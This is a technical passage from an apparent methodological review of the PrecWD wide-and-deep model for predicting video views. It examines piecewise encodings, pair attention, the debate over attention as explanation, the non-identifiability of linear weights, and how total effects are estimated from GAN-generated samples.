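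$$\phi^k(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > t_k \\[4pt] \dfrac{x - t_{k-1}}{t_k - t_{k-1}} & \text{if } t_{k-1} \le x \le t_k \\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } x < t_{k-1} \end{cases}$$

An interval entirely below the value gets a 1, an interval entirely above it gets a 0, and the interval containing the value gets the fraction of its width that lies below the value.

Take a feature that ranges from 0 to 10, cut into five intervals of width 2. The value 5 lies above the first two intervals and halfway through the third, so its encoding is $(1, 1, 0.5, 0, 0)$. Suppose training sets the five weights to $(3, 2, 1, 0, -1)$. The feature then contributes

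$$3 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 5.5$$

At the value 6, the third interval is full, so the encoding is $(1, 1, 1, 0, 0)$ and the contribution is 6, which is 0.5 more than at the value 5.

Each weight is the change in the curve across one interval. Dividing it by the interval's width gives the change per unit, so a weight of 1 here means a change of 0.5 per unit. The curve passes through 0, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 at the interval edges. It climbs steeply at first, is flat between 6 and 8, and then declines. A step that crosses an edge combines two slopes. For example, going from 3.5 to 4.5 adds 0.5 for the half unit in the second interval and 0.25 for the half unit in the third.

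With the piecewise encoding, a feature's contribution has no jumps. A simpler encoding would mark only the interval that contains the value, so that 5 would become $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$. The contribution would then be flat within each interval and jump at the edges, so changing the value by one unit would often leave the contribution unchanged.

More intervals allow a more detailed curve but need more data. A single interval gives a straight line, while a very large number can let the curve fit noise in the training data. Guo and colleagues recommend 5, 10 or 15 intervals.

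Equal-width intervals work poorly when a feature has a few extreme values. Suppose nearly all videos last less than 20 minutes, but one recording runs for ten hours. Ten equal intervals would each span about an hour, so almost every video would fall into the first one. Within that interval, each extra minute would add the same amount to the prediction, an assumption that Xie and Liu criticize in plain linear models. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their app store model by replacing each continuous value with its rank in the data. Choosing intervals that hold equal numbers of videos would help PrecWD in the same way.

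The curve is also flat beyond the edges of the training data. Above the largest training value, every entry of the encoding is already 1, so a further increase adds nothing in this part of the model. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1, the encoding is all zeros or all ones, so only the sum of the weights affects the output and the individual weights have no separate meaning.

### The pair part

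With 854 features there are 364,231 distinct pairs. A separate weight for each of them would be hard to estimate from a few thousand videos. PrecWD instead computes each weight from the pair itself, using a small formula that all pairs share. In slightly simplified notation, Xie and Liu give four steps:

$$s_{jk} = x_j x_k$$

$$u_{jk} = \tanh(w\, s_{jk} + b)$$

$$a_{jk} = \frac{\exp(h\, u_{jk})}{\sum_{p,q} \exp(h\, u_{pq})}$$

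$$y_{\text{pair}} = c \sum_{j,k} a_{jk}\, s_{jk}$$

The first step multiplies the two feature values. The second turns the product into a score between −1 and 1. The third, a softmax, converts all the scores for a video into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The last step takes the weighted average of the products and scales it by $c$. Training has to find only $w$, $b$, $h$ and $c$, regardless of the number of features. The sums run over every combination of $j$ and $k$, so they include each feature multiplied by itself and count every other pair twice.

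The drawback is that the score depends on the product and on nothing else. Nothing in the formula identifies which two features the product came from. Consider a video with four features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: length 0.2, readability 0.6, sentiment 0.3 and medical vocabulary 0.4. Let $w = h = 1$ and $b = 0$. There are sixteen products, and five of them get these weights:

| Product | Value | Attention weight |
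|---|---|---|
| length × length | 0.04 | 5.6% |
| length × readability | 0.12 | 6.1% |
| sentiment × medical vocabulary | 0.12 | 6.1% |
| readability × medical vocabulary | 0.24 | 6.9% |
| readability × readability | 0.36 | 7.7% |

The pair length and readability has no feature in common with the pair sentiment and medical vocabulary, but their products are equal, so both pairs get the same weight for any values of $w$, $b$ and $h$. Because tanh is an increasing function, the weights follow the same order as the products, or the reverse order if $w$ and $h$ have opposite signs.

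The pair part therefore treats all features alike. A video with length 0.2 and readability 0.6 gets the same pair output as one with length 0.6 and readability 0.2 if their other features match, because the two videos produce the same sixteen products. This means the pair part cannot represent a pattern in which length interacts with readability but not with sentiment. Only the deep network can capture such a pattern. When $h$ is zero, all the weights are equal and the pair output is $c$ times the square of the average feature value.

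As printed, Xie and Liu's equations make large products stand out, and a product's size depends partly on the features' units. These products may not be the important interactions that Xie and Liu write the attention mechanism lets stand out. The pair part can still improve predictions, since it adds a curved function of all the features, and Xie and Liu report larger errors without it.

An older model shows what is missing. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Attentional Factorization Machines*, also weight feature pairs by attention, but they first give every feature $j$ its own embedding $e_j$, a list of numbers learned in training. The score for a pair is

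$$a'_{jk} = h^\top \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W (e_j \odot e_k)\, x_j x_k + b\bigr)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $h$ and $b$ are now lists and $W$ a matrix. A softmax then turns the scores into weights, as in PrecWD. Two pairs with the same product $x_j x_k$ can now get different scores, because their embeddings differ.

The two models differ most on yes-or-no features, where the product is 1 for every pair whose features are both present. PrecWD gives all of those pairs the same weight, whereas the model of Xiao and colleagues can weight them differently. Embeddings would also be practical for video data, since ten numbers for each of 854 features come to 8,540 parameters, far fewer than one for every pair.

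Xiao and colleagues considered learning each pair's attention weight directly, but rejected the idea because a pair that never occurs in the training data would get no usable weight. With embeddings, the model can score an unseen pair using what it learned about each feature from other pairs.

### The deep network, the footage and the final sum

The deep network takes the original feature values, not their piecewise encodings. Xie and Liu tried several sizes and settled on three layers of 16 hidden units each, much smaller than the network in PiLiD's simulations, which had six hidden layers with up to 400 units. The smaller network can still represent interactions among any number of features, and it can also learn effects of single features that the curves could have represented.

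The footage goes through two networks in turn. VGG-16, a network originally designed to recognize images, converts each frame into a list of numbers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes these lists in order. It carries a memory $c_t$ from frame to frame and updates it with

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from the current frame. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the result to pass on. After the last frame, a small network turns $h_t$ into the footage's contribution to the prediction.

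The printed formula for this last step can't be quite right, because it ends in a softmax, which makes a list of numbers positive and makes them add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so every video would get the same contribution from its footage. The softmax of several numbers is a list, which the model could not add to the other parts without a further step. Xie and Liu report that removing the footage network makes predictions worse, so their program probably differs from the formula.

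Xie and Liu considered mixing the quantities learned by the footage network with the named features. They kept the two separate because nobody could interpret the learned quantities, which would have cluttered the list of features. They contrast this with Wide & Deep, which they say forces the linear and deep parts to share their inputs. That may be true of how later researchers used the design for explanation, but the two parts of the original app store model had different inputs. The linear part used only combinations of installed and displayed apps, while the deep part also used information such as the user's traits.

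PrecWD then adds everything up:

$$\widehat{ADV} = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\beta + \alpha_1 x_1 + \dots + \alpha_M x_M + \mathcal{S}(x) + \mathcal{H}(x) + \mathcal{U}(v)\bigr)$$

$\widehat{ADV}$ is the predicted average daily views, $\mathcal{S}$ is the pair part, $\mathcal{H}$ is the deep network and $\mathcal{U}$ is the footage network applied to the video $v$. The terms $\alpha_j x_j$ are shorthand for the piecewise curves, so each feature has one weight per interval rather than a single weight $\alpha_j$.

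The outer ReLU sets negative totals to zero, because a video cannot have fewer than zero views. Suppose a change in one feature raises the total by 0.5. The prediction rises by 0.5 if the total was 4, rises from 0 to 0.3 if the total was −0.2, and stays at 0 if the total was −3. The effect of a feature can therefore depend on the footage, even though the footage network never receives that feature as an input.

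### Do attention weights explain anything?

Language models assign attention weights to words, and researchers often treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text classification, question answering and textual inference. Their main model used an LSTM that runs over the text in both directions and produces one list of numbers per word. Attention then averages these lists, and a final layer makes the prediction.

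They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the prediction when the word is removed. They used a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two measures put the words in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On film reviews, attention's average correlation was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with the effect of removing the word. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were below 0.15.

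Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by at most 0.01, and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was nearly the same. An exception was predicting diabetes from hospital notes, where changing the weights did change the output for patients the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words in the notes reveal the diagnosis.

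They think the results were weak probably because the LSTM mixes information across words. The list at the position of "waste" also contains information about the rest of the review, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean the word was important. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both the film reviews and the newsgroup posts.

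Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A model's attention weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace detached that component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they never showed that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to a single number, so it is no surprise that many different weightings lead to the same result.

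They proposed their own tests, one of which fixes all the attention weights at the same value and retrains the model. On the two news data sets, this hardly affected accuracy. If a model doesn't need attention, they argue, its attention weights can't explain much. On diabetes prediction, the F1 score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes data, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words are important that is useful outside the original model. They also trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights were less extreme than those of Jain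 and Wallace and usually worked much worse in the simpler model, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes data.

Wiegreffe and Pinter show that attention weights can carry real information about words, but Jain and Wallace show that a reader can't infer from a word's high weight that the prediction would change without it. The second finding is more relevant to anyone who wants to know what would happen if an input changed.

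Later work has mostly moved towards direct tests. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to get faithful importance scores for the inputs when other methods exist for that purpose. Sarpong and Commey add that relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backward through the layers, conserves the total at each layer, while attention alone does not. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) treats the direct use of attention as still disputed and looks for ways to build the weights into established explanation methods.

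*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews further experiments in which removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes caused severe failures. It concludes that raw attention weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that most of the original debate concerned classifiers, and it studies the question in models that generate text. Its experiments shift 16–24% of the attention and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

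PrecWD's pair part applies attention directly to products of the original features, so it avoids the earlier mixing of inputs that Jain and Wallace suspected was a problem in the LSTM. Different weights could still give the same output, as with any weighted average. For example, products of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 average 0.2 if the middle one gets all the weight, and also if the outer two get half each. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies fully here, because PrecWD's formula can produce only a narrow range of weightings and can't give the middle product the largest weight.

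The same restriction makes the weights useless as an explanation. They rank pairs by the size of their products, which anyone can compute from the feature values without the model. Xie and Liu found somewhat larger errors when they removed attention from PrecWD, so attention seems to help with prediction, but that doesn't make its weights evidence of which features interact.

In the model of Xiao and colleagues, the attention weights give only part of each feature pair's effect on the prediction. In one test case, a user had given a certain tag to a film, so the correct output is 1. The trained model's scores were −1.81 for the pair of user and film, −2.65 for user and tag, and 4.55 for film and tag. With equal weights of one third, these scores nearly cancel, and the prediction is 0.03. Attention changes the weights to 0.34, 0.27 and 0.38, which raises the prediction to 0.39. Although user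 and film (0.34) and film and tag (0.38) have similar weights, multiplying each weight by its score shows that the first pair lowers the prediction by 0.62 and the second raises it by 1.73.

Xie and Liu explain PrecWD's predictions with total effects, which they calculate from those predictions, and not with its attention weights. The weakness of the weights therefore does not by itself make the effects wrong, but it does prevent users from reading in the pair part whether length and readability interact. To find out, a user has to run the model four times on the same video: as it is, with a different length, with a different readability, and with both changes. If the combined change in the prediction differs from the sum of the two separate changes, the features interact in that video.

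## Why are the linear weights not the effects?

In a wide-and-deep model, a linear weight captures only part of a feature's effect, so it can't be read like a coefficient in an ordinary regression. The deep network receives the same features and can also raise or lower the predicted views for each extra minute of video. The predictions don't determine how the effect is split between the linear part and the deep network.

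### Different weights, same predictions

Take a model with one feature $x$, a linear-part weight $w$ and a deep network $d$. For any number $c$,

$$\begin{aligned} f(x) &= wx + d(x) \\ &= (w + c)\,x + \bigl[d(x) - cx\bigr] \end{aligned}$$

The model on the second line has a different weight and a different deep network, but it makes the same prediction for every $x$. If $w$ is 30, choosing $c = -50$ changes the weight to −20. Someone who reads the weights as effects would conclude from the first model that longer videos do better, and from the second that they do worse.

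The argument requires a deep network that can represent the expression in brackets. For a feature that is never negative, such as length, a hidden unit that computes $\max(0, x)$ outputs $x$ unchanged, so one spare unit per layer is enough to carry the term $-cx$ to the output. These units can also reproduce any curve made of straight segments, so PrecWD's piecewise curves can move into the deep network as easily as a single slope.

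*Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) makes this argument about regressions that include a deep network. It notes that the ambiguity, which statisticians call a lack of identifiability, doesn't matter for prediction but makes the linear part impossible to interpret. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) defines the linear part as identified if nothing can move between it and the deep part without changing the training error.

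Joint training optimizes only the sum of the model's parts, so the linear weights are not trained to estimate the total effect. Xie and colleagues call them biased approximations of it, which seems to us to understate the problem, because a biased approximation is still an attempt to estimate the total effect.

Simulations show how large the problem can be, because the true slope is known. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2021) demonstrated their software, *deepregression*, on 1,000 simulated cases in which the outcome was $2x$ plus noise. Ordinary linear regression estimated a slope of 2.01. When they added a deep network that also received $x$, the weight in the linear part was 0.91. The data contained no other pattern, so if the model fitted them well, the missing slope of about 1.1 was in the deep network. Rügamer later ran a larger simulation with up to ten features and true coefficients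 between −2.5 and 2.5. Without a correction, the typical error in the weights was usually above 1.5, which is about the average size of the coefficients.

### PrecWD's weights beside its total effects

Xie and Liu list both quantities for 31 features of their health videos, along with the weights from a version of PrecWD without the deep network. They normalized the values, so signs and rankings are safer to compare than sizes. Four of the features are:

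| Feature | Total effect | Linear-part weight | Weight without the deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description readability | 0.989 | −3.959 | −1.747 |
| Transcript medical knowledge | 0.940 | −1.588 | −0.553 |
| Transcript readability | 0.390 | −2.959 | 0.049 |
| Description length | 0.086 | 5.882 | 2.577 |

The weight and the total effect have opposite signs for nine of the 31 features, including the two with the largest total effects. Description length has the largest weight but ranks 24th by the size of its total effect. Creators who relied on the weights would write long descriptions that are hard to read, whereas the full model predicts more views for readable descriptions and almost no benefit from length. If weights and total effects are on the same scale, the rest of the model must add about 4.9 per unit of description readability to turn a weight of −3.959 into a total effect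 of 0.989.

The last column suggests that the deep network isn't the only cause. Without the network, the weights change a lot, but nine still differ in sign from the full model's total effects. Some of this may be because the smaller model learned different effects. The pair part also uses the same features, and correlated features can exchange weight even in a plain regression. For example, the positive, neutral and negative sentiment of the description all have large positive weights (4.209, 5.288 and 2.594). Common sentiment tools report these three scores as shares that add up to 1. If these scores do too, adding 1 to all three weights and subtracting 1 from the intercept would leave every prediction unchanged.

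The comparison shows that the linear-part weights are a poor guide to what PrecWD computes. The total effect is preferable because it comes from the predictions of the whole model. Xie and Liu point out that the positive total effect of description readability agrees with common perception, while the negative linear weight contradicts it. This is a weaker reason to prefer the total effect, because if PrecWD had learned that readable descriptions lose views, a correct total effect would have been negative too. The comparison doesn't show that either column is true of viewers, and Xie and Liu themselves say that their interpretation implies correlation and not causation.

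### What a good starting point can do

Two trained models can make similar predictions with very different linear parts, and the starting weights can influence which one training reaches. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing PiLiD started from a linear regression with PiLiD started randomly. They simulated data from one random polynomial per feature, plus some interactions.

The differences in accuracy were small. With 20,000 cases and 20 intervals per feature, the average squared error was 0.3044 from the regression start and 0.3055 from the random start. With 10,000 cases and five intervals, the random start did slightly better, at 0.3305 against 0.3407. In several other settings, the regression start was significantly better. The evidence that only the regression start recovered the true curves is a plot of one setting, averaged over 20 runs.

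In the plotted setting, with 15,000 cases and five intervals, the random start also had a slightly higher average error (0.3251 against 0.3147). The plot alone therefore can't distinguish wrong curves from a slightly worse model. But such a small difference in error would probably not alert anyone that the curves were badly wrong.

Starting from a regression is a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee where training will end. It probably worked well here because the simulated outcomes were mostly sums of one-feature curves, so the regression was nearly right before the deep network contributed anything. With real data, nobody can check the learned curves against the true ones.

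### Penalizing the deep part

Another remedy is to add to the training error a penalty that grows with the size of the deep network's weights. Moving a linear term into the deep network then increases the penalty, so training tends to leave the term in the linear part.

How a penalty divides a feature's effect between the linear and deep parts depends on which weights it covers. Suppose, as a simplification, that the deep part is just a second weight on the same feature and that a total slope of 2 fits the data. If the penalty is the sum of both squared weights, it equals $2^2 + 0^2 = 4$ when the whole slope is in the linear part and $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$ when the slope is divided equally. The penalty then favours the equal division, which makes the linear weight half of the total slope. A penalty on the deep part alone favours leaving the whole slope in the linear part. PiLiD's penalty covers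 the weights of both parts, so it doesn't clearly favour the linear one.

Even penalizing only the deep network does not guarantee that the linear weights capture the linear effects exactly. A weak penalty leaves some of the linear effect in the deep network, while a strong one also suppresses the curves and interactions the network is meant to learn. The weights therefore depend on the penalty's strength, which the modeller usually chooses for predictive accuracy.

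### Orthogonalizing the deep part

Orthogonalization replaces this preference with a rule that everything a linear function of the features can express belongs to the linear part. To apply it, put the feature values of all training cases in a matrix $X$, with one row per case and one column per feature. A least-squares regression of the deep network's outputs on $X$ divides them into fitted values, which are linear in the features, and residuals, which are not. The model keeps only the residuals:

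$$f = X\beta + (I - P_X)\,U\gamma$$

Here $U\gamma$ is the deep network's output, $P_X$ is the matrix that turns any list of outputs into its fitted values, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The deep network can still contribute curves and interactions, except for whatever a straight line could fit. Rügamer and colleagues prove that the linear part is identified under this constraint. In the simulation with a true slope of 2, the constraint changed the linear part's weight from 0.91 to 2.00.

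The first version of the method applied the projection throughout training, but networks train on small batches of cases. If a batch has fewer cases than features, a linear regression fits any outputs perfectly, so the residuals are zero and the deep network contributes nothing. This would happen in a model with 854 features and batches of 32 videos. Even with few features, the method can be much less accurate than an ordinary deep network. On a benchmark data set about airfoils, Rügamer measured a squared error of 113 for a network trained this way, compared with 119 for an additive model and 22 for an ordinary deep network.

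Rügamer's alternative is to train the model without any constraint and correct it afterwards. The procedure regresses the trained deep network's outputs on the features, adds the resulting coefficients to the linear-part weights, and subtracts the fitted values from the deep part:

$$\tilde\beta = \hat\beta + X^{\dagger}\,\hat U\hat\gamma$$

The matrix $X^{\dagger}$ performs the regression. The procedure adds to one part exactly what it removes from the other, so no prediction changes. On the airfoil data, the error was 14 with the larger networks and 6 with the smaller ones. Rügamer also applied the correction to a model of US flight delays, built from a data set of about 120 million records. Most of the curves hardly changed, but those for scheduled departure and arrival times changed considerably, and nobody could have told from the uncorrected curves which ones were unreliable.

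If no feature is redundant, the corrected weights are the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the network's own predictions. They are therefore unique, but they only summarize the model linearly and don't give the effect of changing a feature in any particular video.

The model $f = 2a - b + 3ab$ from earlier shows the difference, with $a$ for a plain script and $b$ for a long video. A regression of its predictions on the two features, using the original correlated data, gives

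$$-0.3 + 3.5a + 0.5b$$

Although a plain script has a weight of 3.5, it actually changes the prediction by 2 for a short video and by 5 for a long one. The weight for length is positive, but making a technical video long lowers its prediction by 1, so even a corrected weight can have the wrong sign for some videos.

Orthogonalization also becomes less useful as the linear part grows. With five intervals per feature, the 854 features of the misinformation study would give up to 4,270 columns for 4,445 videos. A regression with that many columns could reproduce nearly anything the deep network had learned. Orthogonalization would leave the predictions unchanged, but it would move almost the whole deep part into curves that fit these particular videos.

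### Purifying the interactions

A term for a pair of features can also contain effects that belong to one feature alone. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with logical functions of two yes-or-no features. Suppose a model adds 1 to the prediction if a script is plain, the video is long, or both. This can be written as an interaction with no separate effect for either feature. It can also be written with each feature adding 1 and an interaction subtracting 1 when both are present. The predictions are identical, but a reader would conclude from the first version that neither feature matters alone and from the second that both do.

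One solution is to define a pure interaction as whatever remains after the single-feature terms account for as much as possible. For a table of pair effects, this means that every row and column must average zero. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the matching single-feature term, which leaves the overall predictions unchanged. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

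For the term $3ab$, the table starts with 3 for a long video with a plain script and 0 elsewhere. If all four types of video are equally common, the plain-script row averages 1.5. Subtracting that average leaves −1.5 and 1.5 in the row and raises the effect of a plain script from 2 to 3.5. The columns now average −0.75 and 0.75. After the algorithm removes those averages as well, the table is pure:

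| | short | long |
|---|---|---|
| technical script | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| plain script | −0.75 | 0.75 |

One pass is enough here because all the cells have equal weight. With unequal weights the algorithm needs more passes, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the remaining impurity shrinks at least as fast as repeated halving.

The result depends on which videos are common. With the original correlated data, the pure interaction is 0.3 where the two features agree and −1.2 where they differ. Purification therefore gives a unique answer only for a stated data distribution, which the analyst has to estimate. Ferrere and colleagues derive an exact formula for features with a limited number of categories, even correlated ones. They show that the answer is unique if every combination of categories can occur, which isn't the case if plain scripts and long videos always go together.

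Lengerich and colleagues designed their algorithm for decision trees and other models whose predictions are piecewise constant. They suggest applying it to other models by first approximating them with piecewise-constant functions. For a network like PrecWD, the purified terms would then be exact for the approximation but only approximate for the network itself.

### Ignoring the weights

PrecWD avoids the problem because its total effect is a difference between two predictions of the whole model, and in such a difference the arbitrary term cancels. For the one-feature model with any $c$,

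$$\begin{aligned} f(x+1) - f(x) &= (w + c) + \bigl[d(x+1) - d(x) - c\bigr] \\ &= w + d(x+1) - d(x) \end{aligned}$$

The effect is the same no matter how training divides the slope between the parts. This also holds with several features, and with PrecWD's floor at zero, because each step uses only the final prediction. The guarantee covers only one trained model, because a second training run could produce a model with different predictions, so its effects could differ too.

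This solution makes the linear part unnecessary for the explanation, and Xie and Liu say their calculation does not depend on the model's separate parts. The piecewise curves may still improve PrecWD's predictions, but its total effects would be equally well defined without them.

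## How is the total effect computed, and is it exact?

Xie and Liu compute PrecWD's total effects in a procedure separate from prediction. They train another network to produce artificial videos, each a list of 854 feature values. To find the effect of raising a script's readability from 60 to 61, they average PrecWD's predictions for artificial videos at each score, then subtract the average at 60 from the average at 61. Repeating this for other scores gives a curve of effects.

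The paper calls the result the "precise" total effect. That is accurate for a single video, because anyone with the trained model can compute the change exactly. The average over many videos is an estimate, and it is unclear from the printed formula which average is being estimated.

### From one video to a curve

Write $F(x, v)$ for PrecWD's prediction for a video with feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_M)$ and footage $v$. If the first feature has the value $c$, the effect of raising it by one unit is

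$$F(c+1, x_2, \dots, x_M, v) - F(c, x_2, \dots, x_M, v)$$

Computing the total effect takes two runs of the model, each including all four parts and the floor at zero. The result is exact except for the computer's rounding.

For an average effect, the other 853 features have to vary. Nobody can go through all their combinations, because even with two possible values per feature there would be $2^{853}$ of them. Xie and Liu therefore use the Monte Carlo method, which averages over $K$ random samples:

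$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[F(c+1, x_{k,2}, \dots, x_{k,M}) - F(c, x_{k,2}, \dots, x_{k,M})\bigr]$$

Their printed version leaves out the subtraction, but their definition of the total effect requires it.

In the earlier model $f = 2a - b + 3ab$, a plain script ($a=1$) adds 2 to the output for a short video and 5 for a long one ($b=1$). If half of all videos are long, the average effect is 3.5. A sample of four videos with only one long video would give $(2+2+2+5)/4 = 2.75$, and larger samples would usually come closer to 3.5.

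Xie and Liu plot effect curves for three features of health videos. One more unit of vocabulary richness in the description raises predicted views when the vocabulary is simple and lowers them when it is already rich, so predicted views peak where the effect crosses zero. Xie and Liu suggest that a richer vocabulary makes a description seem more authoritative at first but eventually makes it too hard to follow. For the readability of the description and the negative sentiment of the transcript, the effect increases with the feature's value.

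A bar chart needs one number per feature. In their paper on GAN-PiWAD, the model that preceded PrecWD, Xie and colleagues take the change over the feature's whole range and divide it by the length of the range:

$$\frac{\bar F(c_{\max}) - \bar F(c_{\min})}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

Here $\bar F(c)$ is the average prediction at the value $c$. The printed formula has a $\Delta$ in front of both terms in the numerator. If $\Delta$ meant the effect of a one-unit change, the formula would give zero for every linear model, because a linear model's effect is the same at both ends. The two terms therefore seem to be meant as average predictions.

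The result equals the average change in the prediction over all the one-unit steps between the lowest and highest values, since the predictions in between cancel. It gives every part of the range equal weight, however few videos lie there. Suppose nearly all the videos are shorter than 20 minutes, but one lasts ten hours, and predicted views rise by 10 per minute up to 20 minutes and then stay flat. The change over the range is 200 views, spread over 600 minutes, so the reported effect is about 0.33 views per minute, even though an extra minute would add 10 predicted views for nearly every video.

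### Generating artificial videos

Xie and Liu considered it necessary to learn the distribution of the features because numerical data are sparse. Few videos, if any, have a readability of exactly 60. They chose a generative adversarial network, in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns random numbers into a list of feature values, and a critic $D$ scores such lists. Their variant is the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), whose critic minimizes

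$$L_D = \mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat x)\rVert_2 - 1)^2\bigr]$$

The first two terms reward the critic for giving low scores to artificial videos $\tilde x$ and high scores to real videos $x$. On its own, this would let the critic increase the gap without limit by multiplying all its scores. The last term prevents that by penalizing the critic when the slope of its score differs from 1. It measures the slope at points $\hat x$ chosen at random on straight lines between pairs of real and artificial videos, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator minimizes

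$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}[D(\tilde x)]$$

so it learns to produce videos that the critic scores highly.

Suppose videos have one feature, and its value is 5 for every real video and 3 for every artificial one. A critic with slope 1 can separate their scores by at most 2, the distance between the two values. As the generator moves its output towards 5, this gap shrinks to zero. The gap therefore measures how far the artificial data are from the real data, as long as the critic is good enough to find the differences.

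In Xie and Liu's training run, both losses levelled off after about 8,000 steps, which shows that training was stable but not that the artificial videos were realistic. To test realism, Xie and Liu reduced the 854 features to ten principal components, which are weighted sums of the features, and compared the mean and variance of real and artificial videos on each component. They did the same for two other generators, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a Bayesian network.

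On the first component, the mean was −2.091 for the real health videos, −2.073 for those from WGAN-GP, and 2.068 for those from the VAE. The latest preprint marks none of WGAN-GP's 20 differences from the real data as significant. An earlier draft gave a p-value of 0.035 for one of the means, but chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05 in 20 tests.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. In both the health-video and misinformation-video studies, the means of the real data and the three artificial data sets add up to zero on every component, apart from rounding, as happens when an analyst fits the components to all four data sets pooled in equal numbers. Principal components follow the directions in which the pooled data vary most, and a bad generator can cause most of that variation. On the first component of the misinformation data, the variance is 35.8 for the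 Bayesian network and 0.328 for the real videos, so the components there mainly describe the Bayesian network's failures. WGAN-GP could match the real data in those directions and still miss much of the variation among real videos.

The variance tests are also inconsistent. For the health videos, the VAE's variance is 3.5 times the real variance on the first component and 3.4 times on the seventh, yet the earlier draft gives p-values of 0.000 and 0.401 for these ratios. The p-value of an F-test for equal variances depends only on the ratio and the sample sizes, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

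Xie and Liu also show that real and artificial videos overlap in a two-dimensional plot and have similar distributions of description readability and of medical knowledge in the transcript. Neither comparison establishes that features combine in artificial videos as they do in real ones, for instance that artificial scripts full of medical terms are as hard to read as real scripts full of them.

### Sampling error and generator error

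The average effect has two sources of error besides any fault in the predictor. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of artificial videos grows. In the example with effects of 2 and 5, the sampling error is typically about 0.15 with 100 samples and 0.015 with 10,000.

Drawing more samples does not reduce generator error. If the generator makes 60% of its videos long instead of 50%, the average effect of a plain script comes out as $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 3.8$ instead of 3.5, even with a million samples. Xie and Liu list their effects to three decimal places without standard errors, so readers can't tell how large the sampling error or the generator error is.

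Xie and colleagues call the estimate unbiased and cite the view that a generator can learn the real distribution exactly if both networks are powerful enough. But even a powerful network can learn only from the available videos, and that study had 4,445. Anything the network adds about combinations absent from those videos is an assumption.

Real data would work as well as generated data for an average over all videos. An analyst could change the readability of each of the 6,528 health videos and average the resulting changes. In the running example, the sampling error with that many videos would be about 0.02, and there would be no generator error. The average would be exact for those 6,528 videos themselves. A generator is useful mainly when the calculation needs many videos with one specific feature value, and whether PrecWD's calculation needs them depends on how one reads its formula.

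### Which average does the formula describe?

Xie and Liu define the average prediction at $X_1 = c$ by the integral

$$\int \cdots \int F(c, x_2, \dots, x_M)\; p(c, x_2, \dots, x_M)\; dx_2 \cdots dx_M$$

where $p$ is the joint density, which says how common each complete combination of values is. In an average, the weights must add up to 1. These weights add up to $p(c)$, which says how common the value $c$ is. Suppose a model predicts 1 for every video. The integral is then $p(c)$, and the effect of one more unit is $p(c+1) - p(c)$. If more scripts score 61 than 60, readability would appear to have a positive effect in a model that ignores all its inputs.

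The formula therefore needs one of two corrections. Replacing the joint density with the density of the other features alone, $p(x_2, \dots, x_M)$, gives partial dependence, which averages over all videos. Replacing the joint density with the conditional density $p(x_2, \dots, x_M \mid c)$ gives a conditional average over only the videos that have the value $c$.

The choice matters even for a model that doesn't use the script, such as $f = b$, which predicts 1 for a long video and 0 for a short one. With the earlier data, partial dependence gives the script an effect of 0, while the difference in conditional averages is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, because plain scripts occur mostly in long videos. A creator who relied on the 0.6 and rewrote a short video's script would not change the model's prediction.

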